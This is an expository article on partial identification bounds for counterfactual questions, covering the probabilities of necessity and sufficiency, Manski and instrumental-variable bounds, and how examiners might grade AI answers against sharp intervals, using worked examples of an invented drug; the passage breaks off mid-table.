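# Grading AI answers to counterfactual questions against partial identification bounds

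## Why some counterfactual questions have only a range for an answer

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if some fact had been different. For example, would a patient who took a drug and recovered have recovered without it? Courts face such questions when they decide who pays for an injury, and doctors when they want to know whether a treatment had any effect on a particular person. For many of these questions, no amount of data yields a single number, but data can still be used to prove that the number lies between two limits. Statisticians call the study of such limits partial identification. The limits also make it possible to grade answers from AI systems or people, because anyone with the data can check whether an answer falls outside them and is therefore wrong.

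### One person, one outcome

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a woman called Ann, who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who did not. That is all she needs to decide, so she takes the aspirin, and her headache goes away. The trial is a much poorer guide to whether the aspirin caused her recovery. Ann knows that she took the aspirin and recovered, but she doesn't know whether she would have recovered without it.

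A counterfactual question has a definite meaning only once someone names the alternative. If Ann had not taken her two aspirins, she might have taken three, switched to paracetamol or, as Dawid and colleagues suggest, tried a wet towel and an early night. From here on, the alternative to treatment is always no treatment.

In this section, x means treatment and x' no treatment, while y means recovery and y' no recovery. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y_x with the treatment and Y_x' without it. If she takes the treatment, we can observe Y_x but never Y_x', and the reverse holds if she declines it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

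Ann could skip the aspirin next time and compare the results, but Holland points out that this comparison rests on two assumptions. Conditions must stay the same from one occasion to the next, and the first trial must not change the result of the second. Hardly anyone would doubt these assumptions when learning what a light switch does by flicking it on and off. They are much easier to doubt for next Tuesday's headache, and a fatal illness leaves no chance for a second trial.

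When the outcome is a plain yes or no, only four pairs of potential outcomes are possible. A person's pair is her response type.

| Response type | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Helped | recovers | does not recover |
| Harmed | does not recover | recovers |
| Never recovers | does not recover | does not recover |

Observing a patient's treatment and outcome narrows the four types to two. A treated patient who recovered was either helped by the treatment or would have recovered without it. The opening question is which of these is true, and her medical record would be the same in both cases.

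### A trial and an observational study

Nobody can see both outcomes in one person, but one group of people can stand in for another. In a randomized trial, the experimenters assign treatment at random, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and everything else that affects recovery. The recovery rate among the treated then estimates the rate the whole population would have if everyone took the drug, and the rate among the untreated estimates the rate if nobody did. Holland describes this as swapping the unobservable effect in one person for the average effect over a population.

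In a trial of an invented drug, 700 of 1,000 treated people recover, and so do 500 of 1,000 untreated people. In symbols, P(y_x) = 0.7 and P(y_x') = 0.5, where y_x stands for "would recover if treated" and y_x' for "would recover if untreated".

Researchers have also run an observational study of the drug in the same population. They let 2,000 people decide for themselves whether to take it and recorded what happened. The figures in brackets are shares of all 2,000.

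| | Recovered (y) | Did not recover (y') |
|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment (x) | 900 (0.45) | 100 (0.05) |
| Declined treatment (x') | 300 (0.15) | 700 (0.35) |

This gives P(x,y) = 0.45, P(x,y') = 0.05, P(x',y) = 0.15 and P(x',y') = 0.35. Of those who chose the drug, 90% recovered, compared with 30% of those who declined it. That is a gap of 60 points, while the gap in the trial was 20. Both studies can be correct, because the people who chose the drug were already in better shape. Half the population would recover untreated, but only 30% of the decliners did. Since the decliners made up half the study, 70% of the choosers would have had to recover without the drug to bring the overall rate to 50%.

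Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers. Confounding can also work in the opposite direction. Dawid and colleagues point out that someone who sees Ann choose to take aspirin may reasonably guess that her headache is bad, and so think she is less likely to recover than the trial rates suggest.

Randomization removes confounding, but it doesn't settle the counterfactual question. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes the belief that it does as a common misunderstanding. The explanation needs only the trial, so the observational study comes later.

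### How far the two recoveries can overlap

In a group of 1,000 people who match the trial rates exactly, 700 would recover if treated and 500 would recover if untreated. How many would recover whether or not they were treated?

The two groups add up to 1,200, and there are only 1,000 people to fill them, so at least 200 people must belong to both. At most 500 can, because the smaller group has only 500 members. The overlap is therefore somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 of the population. The same counting works for any two events with probabilities a and b:

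max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

These are called the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. The idea was already implicit in George Boole's work of the 1850s.

Once someone picks a value for the overlap, call it t, simple subtraction gives the share of every response type:

| Response type | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap | Overlap t |
|---|---|---|---|
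| Always recovers | 0.2 | 0.5 | t |
| Helped | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 − t |
| Harmed | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 − t |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0.3 | t − 0.2 |

Every column adds up to 1 and reproduces both trial rates, but the populations are very different. At the smallest overlap, the drug helps half of all people and harms three in ten, while at the largest it helps one in five and harms nobody. The trial would come out the same in either population. Any overlap t between 0.2 and 0.5 gives another population that fits, but a t outside those limits would make one of the shares negative.

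Throughout the table, the share helped minus the share harmed is 0.2, which is the average effect of the drug. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a thesis that compares methods for computing such limits, uses this identity to show that very different individual effects can produce the same average. In its example, a teaching programme with an average effect of zero might do nothing, or it might help many pupils and set back just as many others.

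The average effect is *identified*: the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it to a single value. The share helped, which the literature calls the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is only *partially identified*, meaning that data and assumptions confine it to a set of values and rule out none in the set. Its *identified interval*, the range it can take across all causal models that fit the data and the assumptions, runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, give the general formula for a trial:

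max(0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')) ≤ share helped ≤ min(P(y_x), 1 − P(y_x'))

These bounds are *sharp*, which means nobody can tighten them without more data or assumptions, because at each end there is a model, here a column of the table, that fits the data and reaches that value. A bound can be correct without being sharp. For instance, the drug helps at most 70% of people, since anyone it helps must recover when treated. That limit allows a claim that the drug helps 60%, but that is impossible with these trial rates. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the wider kind of set an outer region and warns that finding the sharp set can take great care even in simple problems. A grader who uses an outer region will pass some impossible answers.

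For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the interval equals the smallest of the four rates in the trial (recovery and non-recovery in each group). For the invented drug, that is the 30% of treated people who did not recover. For Ann's aspirin, it is the 12% who recovered without it, so the share helped lies between 0.18 and 0.30. If nobody ever recovered untreated, the interval would shrink to a single value, and the drug would have caused every recovery in the treated group.

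A counterfactual question can also have only a range for an answer when the outcome has more than two levels. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a hypothetical trial in patients with latent tuberculosis. Untreated, one patient in six dies within the year and the others stay as they are. On strong antibiotics, half are cured, with side effects, and half develop an extensively drug-resistant form of the disease. If the patients who would have died untreated are all among those who develop resistance, two-thirds of all patients do better on the antibiotics, because resistant disease is still better than death. If they are all among the cured, only half do better. The trial results are compatible with both cases, so they show only that the share who do better is between one half and two-thirds.

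Suppose the patient from the beginning was in the treated group of the invented trial. Scaled to that group, between 200 and 500 of the 700 treated people who recovered did so because of the drug, so the chance that she is one of them is between about 29% and 71%. For Ann, Dawid and colleagues get 60% to 100%. A civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not could find for Ann, provided she resembles the people in her trial, but it could not decide the other patient's case from a range that extends both below and above 50%. If the patient had chosen the drug herself, the trial would be even less useful. In *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) found that trial rates alone place no limit on this chance among people who select their own treatment, because those people may respond quite differently from the population at large.

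### More patients do not narrow the range

Most ranges in medical reports are confidence intervals, which shrink as a study grows. An interval like 0.2 to 0.5 here is different because even an unlimited sample would not reduce it to a single number. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, which is a question of identification, from how much weaker the conclusion becomes when the sample is finite, which is a question of sampling error.

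The invented trial has both sampling error and uncertainty that more data cannot remove. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could easily move the estimated lower limit on the share helped, 0.2, by about 4 percentage points in either direction (a 95% margin), and the upper limit, 0.5, by about 3. With 100,000 people in each group, the margins fall to about 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the limits themselves are still 0.2 and 0.5, because each new patient adds only one outcome, either with the drug or without it. Even a trial on all of humanity would give exact recovery rates with and without the drug, but would not show how many people would recover either way.

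The middle of the interval is no safer a guess than the ends, because the trial data don't favor any value within it. If the two potential outcomes are assumed to be independent, multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 gives an overlap of 0.35, and hence a share helped of 0.35, which is the exact midpoint. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues consider independence almost always unrealistic. A person with a mild case will tend to recover with or without the drug, and a person with a severe case will tend to do badly either way.

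According to Manski, new knowledge about the population or a different kind of data can help narrow the range. The observational study provides a different kind of data because it records what people choose when nobody assigns them anything, which a trial cannot do.

### Grading without an answer key

The trial can't determine the exact share of people whom the invented drug helps, and neither can any future trial of the same design. An examiner who marks a single number as correct therefore has to add an assumption. Choosing 0.2 assumes that the drug harms nobody, and choosing 0.35 assumes that people's outcomes with the drug are independent of their outcomes without it. An AI system that answered 0.4 would be marked wrong in either case, although the trial results are consistent with that answer.

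An examiner can be certain that some other answers are wrong without knowing the true share. An answer of 0.6 is impossible because only people who would not recover untreated can be helped, and they make up half the population. An answer of 0.1 is also impossible because 60% of people would then have to recover either way, but only 50% recover untreated. The only answer the trial fully supports is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, so a system that has to give a single number must go beyond the evidence.

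## Choosing which counterfactual quantity to grade

The interval from 0.2 to 0.5 bounds the share of the whole population that the invented drug helps. A patient who took the drug and recovered is asking about the share among people who also took it and recovered, while someone who went without it and stayed ill is asking about the share among people who also went without it and stayed ill. These shares can differ widely within a single population, so a grader has to choose which one to grade before marking any answers.

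### Necessity, sufficiency, or both

In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Judea Pearl defined three quantities, and he and Tian derived bounds on them in a later paper. Here, y'_x' means "would not recover if untreated".

The *probability of necessity* (PN) concerns people who took the treatment and recovered. It is the share of them who would not have recovered without it:

PN = P(y'_x' | x, y)

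The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) concerns people who had neither the treatment nor the recovery. It is the share of them who would have recovered with the treatment:

PS = P(y_x | x', y')

The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the share helped, counted over the whole population:

PNS = P(y_x, y'_x')

*Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data* (Mueller, 2021) explains PN and PS with a Covid-19 example, where the outcome is infection instead of recovery. PN is the probability that someone who went to the beach and was infected would have avoided infection by staying home. PS is the probability that someone who stayed home and wasn't infected would have been infected at the beach.

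PN is the quantity for assigning blame. Pearl starts from the common judicial standard that a plaintiff should win only if the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage, which means a PN above 50%. Epidemiologists use PN when they ask how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure. PS suits a policy maker who wants to know what an exposure would do to healthy people who have not been exposed. PNS describes a treatment's benefit before anyone has taken it, so it suits a patient who is still deciding, or a health service that wants to know how many people the treatment would help.

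### How the three fit together

Everyone whom the drug would help belongs to one of two cells of the observational study. If such a person chose the drug, she recovered. If she declined it, she did not. Counting the helped people in those two cells therefore counts all of them:

PNS = P(x,y) × PN + P(x',y') × PS

The proof splits the helped, those with both y_x and y'_x', by what they chose:

PNS = P(helped and x) + P(helped and x')

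For people who took the drug, the recorded outcome is Y_x, so "took it and would recover if treated" means the same as "took it and recovered". The first term on the right is therefore P(x, y, y'_x'), which equals P(x,y) × PN. For people who declined, the recorded outcome is Y_x', so the second term is P(x', y', y_x), which equals P(x',y') × PS. This holds regardless of why people chose as they did. It assumes only what Tian and Pearl call consistency, which means that a person who takes the drug by choice has the same outcome she would have had if someone had assigned it to her.

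For the invented drug, the identity is PNS = 0.45 × PN + 0.35 × PS. The table below shows one population of 2,000 that reproduces both the trial rates and the results of the observational study.

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | 630 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Declined treatment | 80 | 420 | 220 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 710 | 690 | 290 | 310 | 2,000 |

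The drug helped 270 of the 900 people who chose it and recovered, so PN is 30%. It would have helped 420 of the 700 who declined it and did not recover, so PS is 60%. Together, these 690 people are 34.5% of the population of 2,000, so PNS is 34.5%, which matches 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.60. Many other populations fit the data equally well, so these percentages are not estimates for the drug.

The weights on PN and PS add up to only 0.8, so PNS is not an average of the two. If both were 30%, PNS would be 24%. The remaining fifth of the population either took the drug and stayed ill or recovered without it, and the drug could not have helped any of them. The identity also means that answers to the three questions can contradict each other even if each is possible on its own.

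### One question, several right answers

Suppose an examiner asks an AI system, "How likely is it that the drug makes the difference between recovering and not?" For the population in the table, the correct answer is 34.5% for a person picked at random, 30% for someone who chose the drug and recovered, and 60% for someone who declined it and stayed ill. An examiner who meant PN would accept only 30%, and so might mark a system wrong even though it had understood the question.

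A question needs to specify the population as well as the quantity. "Took the drug and recovered" describes the 900 people in the observational study, but also people in the trial who were randomly assigned to the drug. If all 2,000 people in the table took the drug, 1,400 would recover, 690 of them because of the drug. So the probability that the drug caused the recovery is 49% for a trial patient, compared with 30% for a patient who chose to take it.

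"Would the drug work for the people who avoid it?" is just as ambiguous. Of the 1,000 decliners, 500 (50%) would recover if they took the drug. But 80 of those would recover anyway, so the drug would help only 420 decliners (42%). PS is 60% because it counts only the 700 decliners who did not recover, and the drug would help 420 of them. The two studies determine only the 50% figure. The trial rate implies that 1,400 of the 2,000 people would recover if everyone took the drug, and 900 of those are choosers, which leaves 500 decliners. The other two figures depend on how many of those 500 would have recovered anyway.

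Even the coding of the outcome can change the answer. If the examiner's data file records "still ill" as the outcome instead of "recovered", the formula for PNS gives the share of people harmed (those who would be ill with the drug and well without it), which is 14.5% in the table.

A gradable question has to spell all of this out so that it has only one meaning, even if the wording is clumsy: "Among people who chose the drug and recovered, what share would not have recovered if they had gone without it?"

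### Combinations that the data do fix

The data can determine some sums and differences exactly even when they only bound the parts. The share helped is 0.7 − t and the share harmed is 0.5 − t, where t is the share who would recover either way. Subtracting one from the other cancels t, so the difference is always 0.2, the average effect. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) credits this identity to a 1986 paper by Sander Greenland and James Robins.

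The same trick shows which other combinations work. Suppose a decision maker puts a value on treating one person of each type, compared with leaving that person untreated: a for those who always recover, h for the helped, d for the harmed and n for those who never recover. The average value of treating everyone is then

a × t + h × (0.7 − t) + d × (0.5 − t) + n × (t − 0.2)

The unknown t drops out when a + n = h + d, a condition that the literature calls gain equality. The condition holds if a person helped counts as +1, a person harmed as −1 and everyone else as 0, and the total is then the average effect, 0.2. If a side effect lowers all four values by 0.05, the condition still holds and the total is 0.15. But if there is no side effect and harming someone counts twice as much as helping someone, d becomes −2 and the total is t − 0.3. Since t can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the total can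 be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.2, and the trial does not show whether treating everyone is better than treating no one.

Koch and Imai (2025, revised June 2026) settled the general case, for any number of treatments and outcome levels, in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They study counterfactual utilities, which place a value on the outcomes a person did not have as well as on the one she did. (They use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.) Such a utility is *additive* if it is a sum of separate scores, one for the outcome under each option, where each score may depend on the decision taken. The sum may also include a term that combines the outcomes in any way, as long as that term is the same for every decision.

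Koch and Imai proved that the data determine the difference in expected utility between any two treatment policies if and only if the utility is additive. The theorem assumes that treatment in the data was as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics, and that every option had some chance of being used. The data determine the expected utility itself, and not just the difference, only if the utility doesn't need the mixed term.

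With only two options, this may not change how decisions are ranked. Suppose a doctor loses a point whenever the option she rejected would have cured the patient. Her choice cannot change how many of the two options would cure the patient, so losing a point for a missed cure ranks her decisions the same way as gaining a point for an actual cure. Koch and Imai show that, with two options, every additive utility gives the same ranking as some ordinary utility that ignores counterfactuals.

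In the paper's example, a judge can release an arrestee, order supervision or order detention. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This regret is additive because it depends on a single unseen outcome. With three options, in general no ordinary utility reproduces the rankings that such regrets produce. The judge's utility might also include an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two outcomes in the same person, and no data on decisions and their results can determine its expected value.

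### Should anyone decide this way?

Some statisticians read the maxim "first, do no harm" as a reason to give harm extra weight, but the equation above does not hold for a utility that does this. Others think treatment decisions should not depend on the shares of people helped and harmed.

Philip Dawid, the longest-standing of these critics, objected in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000) that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or test the assumptions people make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. When Pearl and others proposed basing personalised treatment on counterfactual quantities, Dawid and Senn called the approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They defend the traditional method of comparing the expected results of each treatment for patients like the one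 being treated.

Sarvet and Stensrud say that they promote neither approach, but they point out that when the outcome is death, more people will in general die if policy makers maximise anything other than expected survival. For example, someone who counts harm double and guards against the worst case would withhold the invented drug because the total might be −0.1, and 20 more people in every hundred would stay ill. No one could check afterwards whether the policy had achieved its aim, because no patient ever learns her response type.

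An example that Mueller uses to show the value of PNS also illustrates the danger. A region is short of vaccine. In a hypothetical trial, 57% of people aged sixty and over survive with the vaccine and 37% without it, while among younger people the figures are 55% and 45%. The average effect is 20 points in the older group and 10 in the younger, which would give the older group priority. Mueller then adds observational data, which put the share saved by the vaccine at 20% to 40% of the older group and 40% to 55% of the younger, and concludes that the younger group would come first instead. But the share saved minus the share killed must equal the average effect, so the vaccine would kill 30% to 45% of the younger group and at most 20% of the older. On balance, a hundred doses would save twenty lives if given to the older group and ten if given to the younger.

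That is a strong case against using PNS alone to ration a vaccine, but a weaker one against knowing its value. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain for a while. If it does nothing else, everyone will want it. If it kills one patient in ten, people with mild pain will avoid it, while someone in unbearable pain may accept the risk. The average effect on survival is zero in both cases, but Mueller and Pearl argue that patients are entitled to care about the difference.

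In their main example, a drug raises survival in a trial from 21% to 49% for both men and women. Adding observational data shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl later described the counterfactual approach as "vital for effective decision-making policies", a claim that Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) quote and dispute in their *Rejoinder*.

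The *Rejoinder* reaches the same warning without considering two outcomes in one person. Of every hundred men, 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them survive. The trial shows that 49 would also survive if all hundred took it, so all 30 decliners would die if they took the drug, although 21 of them survive without it. The trial also shows that 21 would survive if nobody took it. The decliners account for all 21, so every chooser would die without the drug. The drug therefore raises survival by 70 points among men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among men who don't. These are ordinary average effects in two groups that a doctor can tell apart by asking. Letting each man choose keeps 70 in a hundred alive.

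Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this was not a coincidence. If the trial and the observational study describe the same population, the data are enough to prove that the drug harms someone if, and only if, its average effect is harmful among the choosers or among the decliners. This convincingly answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect such harm. But the two approaches are not interchangeable, because the theorem concerns only whether the data prove any harm, and the amount of harm can remain unknown. The invented drug raises recovery by 20 points in both groups, from 70% to 90% among choosers and from 30% to 50% among decliners. Neither approach detects harm, yet the drug harms 290 of the 2,000 people in the table.

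In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) go further than Mueller and Pearl and argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will miss some harmful actions.

Another objection is that counterfactual utilities lead to silly choices. Jonas Mikhaeil and Andrew Gelman invented a Russian roulette example, which *The Application Matters* (2026) retells. A player facing a six-chamber gun may switch to a seven-chamber gun, and each gun holds one bullet. Switching is plainly safer. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. Someone who gives a death caused twice the weight of a life saved should therefore refuse to switch.

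That advice depends on assuming that the two guns' outcomes are independent. The chance of being saved by the switch minus the chance of being killed by it is 1/42 however the outcomes overlap, so the same utility favours switching whenever the chance of being killed by it is below 1/42. That chance could be zero, if the six-chamber gun would also kill everyone the seven-chamber gun would kill.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the preference makes sense in other settings. With the same probabilities, cash bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of arrestees and cause one for 12%, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to impose it. They also respond to the objection, made by Sawant and Stensrud among others, that such preferences can be circular. They prove that the standard axioms of rational choice hold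 as long as the decision maker ranks complete sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur. A person can therefore hold such preferences consistently, but to act on them she still needs to know how often a treatment harms people, and the proof doesn't help her find that out.

The two sides are closest on questions about the past. Whether aspirin cured Ann's headache depends on what would have happened if she hadn't taken it, and Dawid himself helped derive the bounds for her case. Sarvet and Stensrud, however, argue that courts can apply American malpractice law without counterfactuals. On their reading, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it, and a court can establish both from ordinary death rates. Under the "more probable than not" standard that Pearl starts from, death rates are often not enough, and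 the court needs PN.

### Marking under each view

A grader who sides with Dawid and Senn would say that a question about what to do has an exact answer. If the invented drug has no side effects and nothing else is known about a patient, she should take it, because it raises her chance of recovery from 50% to 70%. An AI system that advised against it because it might harm some people would lose marks. This grader would use intervals only for questions about blame, and would never ask for the share of patients the drug helps as grounds for a decision.

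A grader who agrees with Pearl and Mueller would call the same question incomplete until the patient says how she weighs a chance of being helped against a chance of being harmed. If she weighs them equally, the answer is again yes. If she counts harm double, the trial alone does not determine the answer, and a system should get full marks for reporting that and lose them for a confident recommendation either way. The grader could also ask separately for the share of patients helped and mark the answer against the interval.

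Both graders use the same arithmetic, so both would reject 0.6 as the share of patients the drug helps. An examiner who wants to avoid the dispute can ask by how many percentage points the drug raises the recovery rate, and accept only 20.

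## Bounds when there is no experiment

The 20-point average effect comes from the trial. Many treatments are never tested in one, so an examiner has only records of what people chose and what happened to them afterwards. For the invented drug, these are the records of the 2,000 people in the observational study. The raw gap between people who chose the drug and people who declined it is 60 points, three times the true effect, but nobody could tell that from this study alone. Without the trial, even the average effect can be narrowed only to a range.

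### Filling in the blanks

Manski (1989), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, showed how to compute this range by treating the question as a problem of missing data. Every record in the study has one potential outcome filled in and one blank. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is a weighted average over choosers and decliners:

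P(y_x) = P(y_x | x) × P(x) + P(y_x | x') × P(x')

Half of the people chose the drug and 90% of them recovered, so the choosers contribute 0.45 to P(y_x). The other half declined the drug, so nobody observed how they would have done with it. Anywhere from none to all of them could have recovered, so they contribute between 0 and 0.5, and P(y_x) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Without the drug, the decliners contribute 0.15 and the choosers between 0 and 0.5, so P(y_x') lies between 0.15 and 0.65.

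The average effect is the difference between these two rates. It is lowest when P(y_x) is 0.45 and P(y_x') is 0.65, which gives −0.20, and highest when they are 0.95 and 0.15, which gives 0.80. Both combinations are possible because the blanks in P(y_x) belong to the decliners and the blanks in P(y_x') belong to the choosers, so one set can take any values whatever the other set does. The bounds are therefore sharp. In terms of the four cells of the study, they are

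−P(x,y') − P(x',y) ≤ average effect ≤ P(x,y) + P(x',y')

The upper limit is the share of people whose records are compatible with the drug helping them. The lower limit is minus the share whose records are compatible with the drug harming them. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out that the distance between the limits is the sum of all four cells, which is always 1. Because no cell can be negative, the range between the limits always includes zero, so with a yes-or-no outcome, observational data alone can never rule out an average effect of zero, however large the study.

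Before anyone collects data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the study cuts the range in half. Molinari accepts that the bounds carry information, but also that the data cannot determine the sign of the effect, so any conclusion about the sign has to come from assumptions. If a grader uses these bounds, a system guessing at random between −1 and 1 would pass half the time.

The method also needs an outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value. Recovery has both, but income has no maximum. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the missing values could then be any amount, so the data would place no limit on the average.

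### Assumptions about responses and choices

We can narrow the range by assuming that the drug never prevents anyone's recovery. Economists call this assumption *monotone treatment response*, and it is the same as monotonicity. The 300 decliners who recovered would also have recovered with the drug, which raises the lower limit on P(y_x) from 0.45 to 0.60. The 100 choosers who stayed ill would also have stayed ill without it, which lowers the upper limit on P(y_x') from 0.65 to 0.60. The average effect is now between 0 and 0.80.

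The assumption that the drug harms nobody already implies that its average effect cannot be negative, so the data did not contribute to this conclusion about the sign.

*Monotone treatment selection* assumes that the choosers would have at least as high a recovery rate as the decliners if both groups took the drug, and also if neither did. The decliners' recovery rate with the drug is then at most the 90% seen among the choosers, and the choosers' rate without it is at least the 30% seen among the decliners. That puts P(y_x) between 0.45 and 0.90, P(y_x') between 0.30 and 0.65, and the average effect between −0.20 and 0.60. The upper limit on the average effect is now the raw gap between the two groups' recovery rates. If healthier people tend to choose the drug, this gap can overstate its effect but cannot understate it.

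Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, warn readers not to confuse monotone response with monotone selection. In their main application, the effect of schooling on wages, monotone response means that an extra year of school never reduces anyone's wage. Monotone selection means that people who stay in school longer would earn at least as much on average as those who leave earlier, even if both groups had the same schooling, perhaps because they are more able. Someone could accept either assumption and reject the other.

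With both assumptions, the invented drug's average effect lies between 0 and 0.60. In an earlier paper, *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper assumed that average wages at any given level of schooling do not fall as aptitude test scores rise. This assumption alone hardly narrowed the range for the returns to schooling, but combined with monotone response and monotone selection, it gave fairly tight bounds.

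Selection can also run the other way, as it may with Ann's aspirin. An examiner might reasonably assume that the invented drug attracts the people who are least likely to recover. Decliners would then recover at least as often with the drug as choosers did (90%), and choosers would recover no more often without it than decliners did (30%). The average effect would be between 0.60 and 0.80. This range is narrow and excludes zero, but the true effect is 0.20, so an examiner who used the range would fail a system that answered correctly.

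*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes the opposite case. If healthier people choose a treatment and still do worse than those who decline it, the monotone selection assumption alone shows that the treatment does harm on average. Because an assumption about selection can determine the sign of an effect, assuming the wrong direction of selection can lead to the wrong sign.

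### Instruments

An *instrument* changes who takes the treatment but does not affect the outcome in any other way. Suppose the researchers had picked half of the 2,000 people by lottery and sent them a letter recommending the drug. Everyone would still decide for themselves whether to take it, so this would not be a trial of the drug. The table splits the observational study by who got the letter.

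| | Chose drug, recovered | Chose drug, stayed ill | Declined, recovered | Declined, stayed ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 610 | 90 | 50 | 250 |
| No letter | 290 | 10 | 250 | 450 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 300 | 700 |

Because of the lottery, the two groups should be alike apart from chance, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug should be the same in both. Among people with a letter, that rate is between 0.61 and 0.91, depending on how those who did not take the drug would have fared with it. Among people without a letter, it is between 0.29 and 0.99. The rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.61 and 0.91. The corresponding ranges for recovery without the drug are 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.55, which overlap from 0.25 to 0.55. The average effect is therefore between 0.06 and 0.66. Because this range is entirely above zero, anyone who accepts the letter as an instrument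 can conclude without a trial that the drug does more good than harm.

Economists call these intersection bounds. Manski gives an example with three clinicians, whose patients' survival rates under some treatment lie between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the patients are alike, the rate must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The third range sets the lower end and the second sets the upper end, so the first range doesn't affect the result, even though it is the narrowest.

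Specialists may see sicker patients than family doctors do, in which case the clinician cannot serve as an instrument. Choosing who gets the letter by lottery avoids this problem, but it cannot guarantee that the letter affects recovery only through the drug. The letter might also remind people of their illness and lead them to rest more.

Overlapping the ranges does not always give the narrowest bounds an instrument allows. Imagine a different drug, which half the people take if they get a letter and half take if they don't. Everyone who takes it after a letter recovers. Everyone who takes it without a letter stays ill, as does everyone in either group who doesn't take it. The overlapping ranges put the average effect between 0 and 0.5. But the people who would take the drug after a letter would recover on it, and those who would take it without one would not, so nobody would take it in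 both situations. Each set is half the population, so everyone would take it in exactly one situation and go untreated in the other. Since nobody who went untreated recovered, nobody would recover without the drug. Half would recover with it, so the effect is exactly 0.5.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper from 1994, worked out how to do this kind of reasoning for any data. They combine four ways of reacting to the letter (always taking the drug, never taking it, following the letter's advice or doing the opposite) with the four response types, which makes sixteen kinds of people. The bounds are the smallest and largest average effects that any mixture of these people can produce while fitting the data. For a yes-or-no treatment, outcome and instrument, *IV-ICL* (2026) gives a formula in which the lower limit is the largest of eight expressions and the upper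 limit is the smallest of another eight. For outcomes with more levels, Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds*, proved that the number of expressions has to grow exponentially with the number of levels.

Balke and Pearl wrote that Manski's instrument bounds were not tight, meaning not sharp, but *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* calls them tight. Both are right because they start from different assumptions. Manski assumed only that the groups with and without a letter would have the same average outcomes. Balke and Pearl assumed that the groups contain the same mix of people, and the argument about the imaginary drug depends on that assumption.

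For the invented drug, the Balke and Pearl bounds are again 0.06 to 0.66. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) helps explain why. When nobody does the opposite of what the letter recommends, the sharp bounds come from assuming the worst and best cases for people whose choice the letter does not change. Here 30% take the drug even without a letter and 30% decline it even with one, so the range is 0.60 wide.

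The same assumption gives an exact answer for the other 40%. Recovery was 66% among people with a letter and 54% among people without one. This 12-point difference must come entirely from the 40% who followed the letter's advice, so the drug raised their recovery rate by 12/0.4 = 30 points. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, and many prefer this single number to a range. But it describes only people whose choice depends on a letter. A system that gave 30 points as the effect on the whole population would be wrong, even though its answer would fall within the interval.

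### How much to assume

The table collects the results for the invented drug. Its last row assumes *exogeneity*, which means that choosers and decliners would respond alike.

| Assumption | P(y_x) | P(y_x') | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.15 to 0.65 | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| Monotone response | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.80 |
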